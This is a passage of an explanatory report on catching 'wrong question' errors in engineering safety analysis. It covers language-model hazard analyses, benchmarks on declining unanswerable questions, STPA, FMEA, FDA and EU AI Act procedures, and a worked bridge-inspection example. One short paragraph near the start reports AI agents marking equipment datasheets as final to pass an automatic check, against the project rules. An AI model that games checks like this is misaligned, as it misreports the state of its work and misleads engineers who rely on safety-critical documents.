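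This prevents the model from skipping a command on its list. But if the description of the drainage station left out the operator and the model didn't add her, the analysis would have no slots for her commands and would look complete without them. The tool's eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards, and none compares the description with the real station. The tool does instruct the model to seek clarification and confirm the scope. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the full set of 21 instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but this doesn't show how much those two instructions contributed.

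A list of hazards written by a language model can narrow what engineers look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a home-care robot for elderly people. A model trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit what a person with dementia might do around the robot. Engineers who start from that list will tend to check its entries instead of looking for other hazards. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70% of the effort goes into checking, but did not measure this.

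A summary can also make an analysis appear to answer more than it did. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes AI agents that designed an ammonia plant and wrote a HAZOP for it. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose too high. The agents produced 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. They labelled every entry as a proposal, and the paper states that no HAZOP team has met. A manager who reads only a summary such as "72 scenarios analysed, 46 actions identified" would not know either fact.

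In the same project, a reviewer found equipment datasheets marked as final to pass an automatic check, although the rules said they should remain drafts until someone had checked them. (The check failed anyway, because weights and nozzle locations were missing.)

### How good are the analyses?

A HAZOP team starts by defining the scope and aims of the study, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results may be questionable if the boundary is too wide or poorly defined. Most of the evidence about language models concerns the work done after the scope and aims are set.

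Several of the available numbers are second-hand, from studies that Siddique cites. In one, researchers had four leading models write HAZOPs, and only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid. In another, which used STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed. Siddique also cites work on FMEA, which lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. He says that models produce many hazards, but often generic ones.

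*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early experiment with more encouraging results. A human analyst worked with ChatGPT on three versions of a simple system. According to Siddique, 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. That figure doesn't measure how much of the information the analyst would have thought of alone.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA to automatic emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but in the abstract of the journal version they add that it could outperform human experts with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone and found weaknesses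 in both. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy, but they tested models on tasks from existing analyses by engineers and researchers, who had already chosen the system and its boundary.

The most detailed comparison with engineers comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. In every case, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the traffic, weather and speeds vary. The model does the same work that certified engineers had already done. It describes the accident that could follow, says who is at risk, and rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the accident. A table in the safety standard ISO 26262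 converts the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the requirements are.

The models identified who was at risk well but often assigned the wrong safety level. GPT-5.5 matched the engineers' level in 41.5% of cases, and the best result for any model was 53.3%. Because the lowest level is common, a model can get many matches by assigning it often. On a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, the best score was 0.261 out of 1. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

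When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models put hazards that the engineers had placed in a higher category into the lowest one 41.0% of the time, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked. This mistake is dangerous because the lowest category calls for no special safety measures.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards better than they rate them. One of their own scores makes this less clear. It measures whether a description gives the right chain of events in the right circumstances, and no model scored above 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the engineers described a car hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead on a downhill road, while the model described a rear-end collision on a straight road. The scenario mentioned the gap, so the model should have included it. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information.

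### Inside the boundary and outside it

All of these mistakes fall inside the boundary of the analysis. The models were given the malfunction as an input, so the comparison can't show whether they would have identified a different malfunction. Boeing's simulator tests had the same limitation, because they started from a moving stabilizer instead of a failed sensor.

Scoring a model against an expert's list can even favour the narrower analysis. Suppose a plant has 25 hazards, of which 20 lie inside the boundary that the engineers drew. Their list contains only those 20, and two models try to reproduce it:

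| | Found inside the boundary (20) | Found outside it (5) | Score against the list | Share of all hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 0 | 90% | 72% |
| Model B | 16 | 3 | 80% | 76% |

Model B found more of the plant's hazards but gets the lower score. A strict marker would also count its three additional hazards as errors. Scoring the models properly would require the full list of 25 hazards, but Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system is in use that a list of its hazards is complete.

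### Questions without an answer

A related but easier skill is noticing that a question can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in 20 models, using questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, some rested on a false premise, and some had no known answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or explain why the question can't be answered.

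The models identified nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in a medical one, and larger models did little better than small ones. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could recognise internally that a problem was unsolvable without saying so. In a separate series of models, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models declined less often after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect that the reward caused this but have not proved it. Instructions describing when to decline helped models both with and without the additional reasoning training.

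These models are now old, and the results for newer ones are mixed. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in land shown in satellite images. For 12 of the questions, the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Each model got every question three times:

| | Declined when the evidence was insufficient | Declined when asked to recognise something the images could show |
|---|---|---|
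| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 runs | 40.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol distinguished the two kinds of question well. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record in the first column is less impressive because it also declined many questions that had an answer. At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5 of the 36 runs.

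*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. A model that could identify the correct answers should have declined to answer far more often after the change. The rate rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models differed much more in their general tendency to decline, with rates from 0% to 63% when the correct option was present.

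Giving a model more material doesn't always make it better at declining questions it can't answer. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), GPT-5 mini correctly declined 43% of unanswerable questions with no documents and 70% after one search for relevant documents. When it could search repeatedly, the figure fell to 53%. A tool that lets a model search a plant's files for hazards might have the same problem.

Questions with false premises are closer to misframed questions, because the user has assumed something false. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested 110 such questions on a small model that runs on a user's own device. The model invented an answer to 69% of them, far more than other small models did. This result is weak evidence about the much larger models that an engineering company would probably use.

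Some current models handle unanswerable questions very well when the evidence is plainly missing, so the claim that even the best models struggle with them no longer holds everywhere. The Arctic questions show that these models can still fail to notice that an answer is missing. The newer figures compare different models, so they don't show whether reasoning training still makes a model less likely to decline to answer.

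### Wrong setup or wrong arithmetic

When a model gets an engineering problem wrong, did it misunderstand the problem or miscalculate? Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, whose current version covers models released in 2026, tested 11 models on problems from five branches of engineering. The best got almost 99% of the available marks. Three experts then read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models. The table shows the label that most of the experts chose:

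| | Wrong answers read | Wrong setup or assumption | Wrong formula or principle | Calculation | Other, or no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 2 | 5 | 29 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 7 |
| Total | 137 | 13 | 23 | 87 | 14 |

A wrong setup accounts for about 9% of these answers and a calculation error for 64%. The experts considered the more fundamental errors first, so an arithmetic slip would not have hidden a wrong setup. Setup and formula errors were rarer on the easy problems, where experts blamed calculation in 88% of their readings. As models get better at arithmetic, setup errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors even if they don't become more common. Without the 87 calculation errors and the seven answers in which the experts found no error, setup errors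 would account for 13 of the remaining 43 answers, or 30%.

The sample can't show how often a model would misframe a real analysis. The problems resemble exam questions, with the goal and the necessary data supplied as text, so someone else has already done the framing. A wrong setup is therefore a wrong answer to the right question. The experts also read only wrong answers, so they would have missed any Type III errors, which would be among the correct ones.

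A separate test by Gull and colleagues suggests that a second model may not catch the problem either. They planted 60 misstated rules in solutions that still reached the correct number. Their automatic checks found none of them, and each of four language models flagged at most about a third as errors.

### Could a model suggest a better question?

A language model is trained on material about accidents in many industries, and asking it another question takes almost no effort. If an engineer asks, "What does this description leave out that could change the decision?", it might mention the operator or the access road. Siddique recommends, on theoretical grounds, that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask a model what they missed. That way, the model's list can't limit what they think of at the start, although they may still drop a good idea because the model didn't mention it.

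Tetteh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used their tool to analyse AI-assisted safety tools, including the tool itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together raised issues matching all eight principles the researchers had adopted for governing such tools, such as recording which model each run used. A weaker pair of models matched three. The measure is crude because it only detects certain words, and the researchers themselves had chosen to treat the tool as the system to be analysed. Once they had, the models raised the most issues of this kind when the prompt contained no principles, which suggests that the choice of system mattered more than the instructions.

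None of these results measures how often a model proposes a framing that a team has overlooked and that would change the team's decision. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers a set of old analyses, some of them misframed, and letting half of the engineers use a model. The analyses would have to be obscure, because well-known cases such as Piper Alpha are probably in the training data of any current model.

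The test should also count useless objections. If most analyses are sound, most of a model's objections could be false alarms, as with the sepsis alerts. The model could still be worth using if its objections are quick to check, for example by asking a technician how often the acid pumps are serviced.

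## Methods for catching the wrong question before deployment

Engineers and regulators have several procedures that can expose a wrong question before a system goes into use. Most require someone to write down the system's purpose early, so that someone else can object. They differ mainly in who writes the purpose down and who can object.

### Validating the requirements

Validation is the most basic of these procedures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate a system's requirements, which describe what it should change in the world, from its specification, which describes how it should do so. For the town's drainage station, the requirement might be that no house floods in a storm, and the specification might be that either pump starts when the operator presses a button.

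Engineers validate the requirements by asking whether a system that met them would be safe, given the hazards they have listed and their assumptions about its surroundings. They then verify that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished system satisfies the specification, and that anything extra, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation can't, because it depends on what people know about the world. If an engineer writes down the assumption that "the operator can always reach the button", a colleague who has seen the road there flood can correct it. If the assumption is wrong but unstated, the system will probably still pass verification.

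The best-known evidence that requirements deserve this attention comes from Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet about why control systems fail, and its analysis of incidents is unchanged from the first edition of 1995. It covers 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the counts follow:

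| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44% may not apply to control systems in general, though people often quote it as if it did. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, so its cases may not be typical, and even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 61%. The figure is also not the share of Type III errors, because a specification can be inadequate when it describes the right function but not how reliable that function has to be. Since every case was a failure, the sample can't show how often a poor specification does no harm. Hodgins (2024), in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, thinks that industry has made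 progress with such errors since 1995 but still needs clearer specifications.

Learned models make validation harder. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that AI applications generally have no specification of how they should behave. Engineers therefore have little to compare the requirements with, and hazard analysis becomes very difficult. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system that contains the model, including its operators, before analysing the model's own hazards.

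### Asking the people affected

Engineers mostly discuss validation among themselves. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommends involving others before the analysis starts. The agency in charge asks the people who will make the decision or be affected by it which options they see and what harm worries them. Analysts use the answers to decide what to estimate, and the agency plans to revisit the question as it learns more.

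This can expose a missing option. In the early 1990s, California was spraying the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, which threatened a $2 billion industry. The debate was largely about the health risk to residents, including whether they would stay indoors during spraying, and it took for granted that the flies had only recently arrived on infested fruit and so could be eradicated by spraying. Critics argued that the flies were already breeding in the state, in which case spraying would not work as claimed. Even a perfect estimate of the health risk would not have settled that dispute. If the critics were right, the state should have been comparing spraying with biological control.

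It can also change what analysts add up. Chester, a poor industrial city in Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator when a company proposed a plant for decontaminating soil. The state planned to estimate the additional risk from the new plant. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal environmental agency agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole. Suppose the limit for one plant is an additional cancer risk of 10 in a million, and each of ten plants adds 8 in a million. Each plant would pass its own analysis, but together they would add 80 in a million.

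Consultation won't reveal a danger that none of the participants knows about, and it doesn't make people agree. The United States spent billions of dollars assessing permanent disposal of nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, while many people thought it should have been studying temporary storage. The National Academies say that a better process can reduce only those conflicts that come from causes such as misunderstanding, mistrust and neglect of someone's point of view.

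### STPA, from losses to commands

STPA is a more systematic way to find what an analysis has left out. According to Leveson's *STPA Primer* (2013), the method has the same aim as other kinds of hazard analysis, which is to find the scenarios that lead to hazards and so to losses. But it works down from the losses, whereas FMEA works up from the individual parts.

For the drainage station, the analysts would first list the losses, such as drowned residents and ruined homes. Then they would name the hazard, which is water rising while neither pump is running. Next they would draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The operator starts and stops the pumps, a gauge tells her the water level, and a duty manager sends her to the station. The analysts would then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

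| The command "start the pumps" is... | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The access road floods before the operator arrives |
| Given when it is unsafe | A technician is working on a pump when she starts it |
| Given at the wrong time | She arrives after water has entered the houses |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | She switches the pumps off while it is still raining |

Finally, they would work out what could cause each case and write a requirement to prevent it, such as a remote switch. An engineer who began with a list of pumps, motors and cables might never have thought about the road. But STPA depends on what goes into the first two steps. If nobody lists damage to the river downstream as a loss, the analysts won't look for ways that pumping polluted water could cause it.

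In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, of which 30 were distinct. Eight appeared only in the FMEA and 11 only in the STPA. (A diagram in the paper gives nine for the STPA, but two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA.) Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods give similar results.

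Each method therefore missed at least a quarter of what the two found together, which is a reason to use both if the budget allows. But the study compares one analysis of each kind on one system, so a different analyst might have made as much difference as a different method. The STPA also began with an existing diagram of the control structure, so the comparison can't show which method is better at deciding what belongs in the diagram. A Type III error like the one in the drainage-station example would arise in that decision.

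The way FMEA ranks hazards can itself misframe the question. This study scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplied the three scores to set its priority. A probability of 0.01% scored 1 and one of 50% scored 5, so a failure 5,000 times as likely counted for only five times as much. The detectability scale, as printed, is also reversed. It gives 5 to failures that existing controls will almost certainly detect, which raises their priority. This may be an error in the description, but a company that copied the scale would get the wrong priorities even if its arithmetic were correct.

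### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, as when low sun dazzles a camera or a driver trusts a feature too much. Developers describe what a function should do and its limits, then look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including foreseeable misuse. They change the design or restrict its use, test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for others. Such an analysis could have examined both the changing classifications in the Tempe crash and the operator's inattention.

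Finding unknown scenarios is the difficult part, but testers can roughly estimate how often new ones will come up. Suppose test drivers record 200 dangerous situations, and ten of them are of a kind that came up only once. A common statistical method then estimates that about 10/200, or 5%, of future dangerous situations will be of a kind nobody has recorded. This holds only for the same mix of roads and weather, so it would not have helped the company that wanted to send its trucks up the mountain. The standard also assumes that somebody has already chosen the function. It can help make automatic lane changing safer, but it isn't meant for deciding whether drivers need that feature.

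### Stating what a model is for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a seven-step procedure that starts by defining the question. The draft guidance (FDA, 2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version. Crowell & Moring's *FDA proposes framework to assess AI model output credibility* (2025) lists the steps in order. The company defines the question of interest, defines the context of use, and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

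The question of interest is the question the model should help answer, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) stresses that it must be specific. The FDA defines the context of use as how the model is used to address that question. Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

One example in the draft is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The question of interest is which participants don't need to stay. Because the model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, its risk is high and the company needs strong evidence.

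Writing the question this way should help a reviewer notice a problem like the one with asthma and pneumonia. The earlier participants were all in hospital, so a model trained on their outcomes may predict a low risk for people who were safe only because someone was watching them. But the seven steps don't require this comparison, so a reviewer who looks only at accuracy could still approve the model.

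The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider (usually the developer) intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. If it does, the provider has to manage the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Customers who change a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk take over the provider's duties, so they have a reason to notice that they are asking a new question. However, the Act can't prevent a provider from stating a purpose as vague as "supports maintenance decisions", which rules out almost no uses.

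An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed providers' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Assurance cases with recorded doubts

An assurance case is a more general form of the safety case. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence or still smaller claims. Bloomfield and Rushby think a strong case also requires a deliberate attempt to refute it. Reviewers record each doubt beside the claim it threatens, and the doubt stays on record until someone answers it or openly accepts it as a remaining risk.

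For the weld classifier, the main claim might be that the site can safely use the hybrid strategy, in which an inspector sees only some of the radiographs. One supporting claim would be that the model's four categories cover everything that matters on a radiograph. A reviewer might write, "What about damage to the pipe wall beside the weld?" More tests on the same four categories would not answer this, so the site would have to find out how common such damage is.

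Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. A modern airliner needs a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours, so demonstrating its safety by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If engineers already have good reason to think a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours of successful testing can support confidence in roughly another 10*n*. The assurance case is supposed to supply that reason. If its main claim is about the wrong thing, the additional confidence is unjustified, and the tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

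The method's weakness is that the developer usually writes the case and also wants it approved. Recorded doubts help only if the reviewers are independent, know the site, and have time to think of things the developer left out.

### A model that chooses which bridges to inspect

Suppose a county has 300 bridges and can afford to inspect 100 of them this year. A company offers a model, trained on old inspection reports, that predicts how likely inspectors are to rate a bridge as "poor". The county has already put weight limits on its corroded steel bridges. The figures are invented:

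| Type of bridge (100 of each) | Would get a "poor" rating | Have a dangerous defect that nobody knows about |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, with known corrosion | 70 | 1 |
| River, with shallow foundations | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 5 | 1 |

The model correctly predicts rates of 70%, 10% and 5%, so the county inspects the steel bridges. Inspectors confirm that most of them are in poor condition, which the county already knew, and find one new danger. Inspecting the river bridges would have revealed five, since floods can wash away the soil around their foundations. If each unknown defect has a one-in-50 chance per year of causing a collapse that kills five people, it adds 0.1 expected deaths a year. Choosing the wrong bridges therefore leads to up to 0.4 more expected deaths a year.

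The FDA's first two steps would address this mistake. The company's question is "Which bridges will inspectors rate as poor?" If the county has to write down the question its decision depends on, it is more likely to write "At which bridges would an inspection reveal a danger that we don't know about?" For the context of use, it would write that the model alone chooses the bridges and that the other 200 get no inspection this year. A reviewer could then see that the target variable doesn't match the question. The county might need a model trained on newly discovered defects, or only a list of river bridges with shallow foundations.

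STPA would change a different question. The loss is people dying in a collapse, and the hazard is traffic on a bridge that can't carry it. Two commands matter, "inspect this bridge" and "close this bridge", and either could come too late. Suppose a flood in mid-November causes all five defects on the river bridges. Inspectors visit in mid-May, and their reports then wait three months for an engineer who can close a bridge. If the risk of collapse is the same all year, the expected deaths over the year after the flood are:

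| Inspection | Closure | Months open with a defect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 0.50 |
| In May | Three months later | 9 | 0.38 |
| In May | Same day | 6 | 0.25 |
| Two weeks after the flood | Three months later | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Two weeks after the flood | Same day | 0.5 | 0.02 |

So even if the county picks the right bridges, its present timetable prevents only a quarter of the deaths. The question changes from "Which bridges should we inspect?" to "How do we get traffic off a damaged bridge in time?", and much of the answer doesn't involve the model. But the county could not have used STPA to choose which 100 bridges to visit, because STPA doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is.

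### Evidence that the methods work

The bridge example contains both mistakes by design, so it can't show that either method would catch them in a real county. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The National Academies admitted in 1996 that many of their examples of involving the public had not been carefully evaluated, and that the parts of the process had no clear definition of success. In one project, on the environment of South Florida, redefining the problem as managing a whole ecosystem appears to have changed the dialogue about the region's future, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it led to better decisions.

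Aviation offers the longest record, but its accident history alone doesn't show how much these methods help. Engineers routinely analyse hazards and validate requirements, and modern aircraft very rarely have accidents, but the 737 MAX shows that mistakes in requirements still get through. The methods may be preventing most such mistakes, or aircraft may be safe mainly for other reasons, such as redundant equipment and well-trained pilots.

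The comparison of FMEA with STPA counted hazards, which are easier to count than improved decisions. The test suggested earlier for language models would also work here, with each team of engineers randomly assigned a method. Until someone runs such a test, the case for these methods rests mostly on the plausible argument that people are more likely to correct a question they can see.

### How wide to look and how long to wait

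The written question can itself be wrong. Under the FDA's framework, a company writes its own question of interest and has an incentive to choose one it can already answer with its model. The bridge company could go through all seven steps with "Which bridges will inspectors rate as poor?" and correctly conclude that its model is credible for that question. Someone who doesn't benefit from the sale should therefore apply the earlier test: imagine a perfect answer to the question, and ask whether it would lead to the right decision.

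That test works badly when people disagree about what the decision is. *Understanding Risk* quotes a critic who complained that risk analysts ask which environmental problems we can ignore, when they should ask how we can avoid exposure to hazards. A factory owner might prefer the first question and her neighbours the second. The National Academies note that both questions leave out the cost. An official then has to choose a question and defend the choice in public.

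People who start to widen a question may find it hard to stop. The county could ask whether it should replace bridges instead of inspecting them, then whether safer road junctions would save more lives for the same money, then whether a clinic would save even more. The National Academies concede that reopening every judgment in every decision would make risk analysis "inordinately complex and resource intensive." They suggest concentrating on the judgments that are likely to be contentious and matching the process to the situation.

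In practice, an analysis can be limited to options the decision-maker has the power to choose. The head of bridge inspections can leave out a clinic because she can't build one, but a mayor who controls the whole budget has to consider it. The National Academies make a similar point about federal rules on water pollution. A mayor may have to choose between reducing pollution and reducing traffic accidents or violent crime, so an analysis of the water alone may be of little use to him. Within those limits, the value of information is a rough guide to when to stop widening the analysis, although nobody can calculate it for a factor they haven't thought of.

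Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Adelard mentions robots that could enter areas of nuclear sites that are dangerous for people. Even if such a robot works, people may have to keep entering those areas until its review ends.

The two risks can be compared. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposal answers the wrong question. Suppose it would save $B$ lives a year if the question is right and cost $L$ lives a year if it is wrong, and that without a review it would take $T$ years for anyone to notice. A review that takes $d$ years and always catches the error is worth the wait if

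$$q\,L\,T > (1-q)\,B\,d.$$

Nobody knows $q$ for a typical proposal, but if $B$ and $L$ are equal, the value above which a review is worthwhile depends only on the two times and the share of errors the review catches. If an error would otherwise last five years, a three-month review is worthwhile when $q$ is above about 5%, or about 9% if the review catches only half of such errors. If people would notice the error within six months anyway, $q$ has to be above 33%.

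The comparison favours a careful review where harm is rare or slow to appear, as with bridges and refineries, and a small, closely monitored trial where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage. The two can also be combined. A nuclear site could send its robot into one area under supervision while reviewers consider whether the robot should be working in the others.
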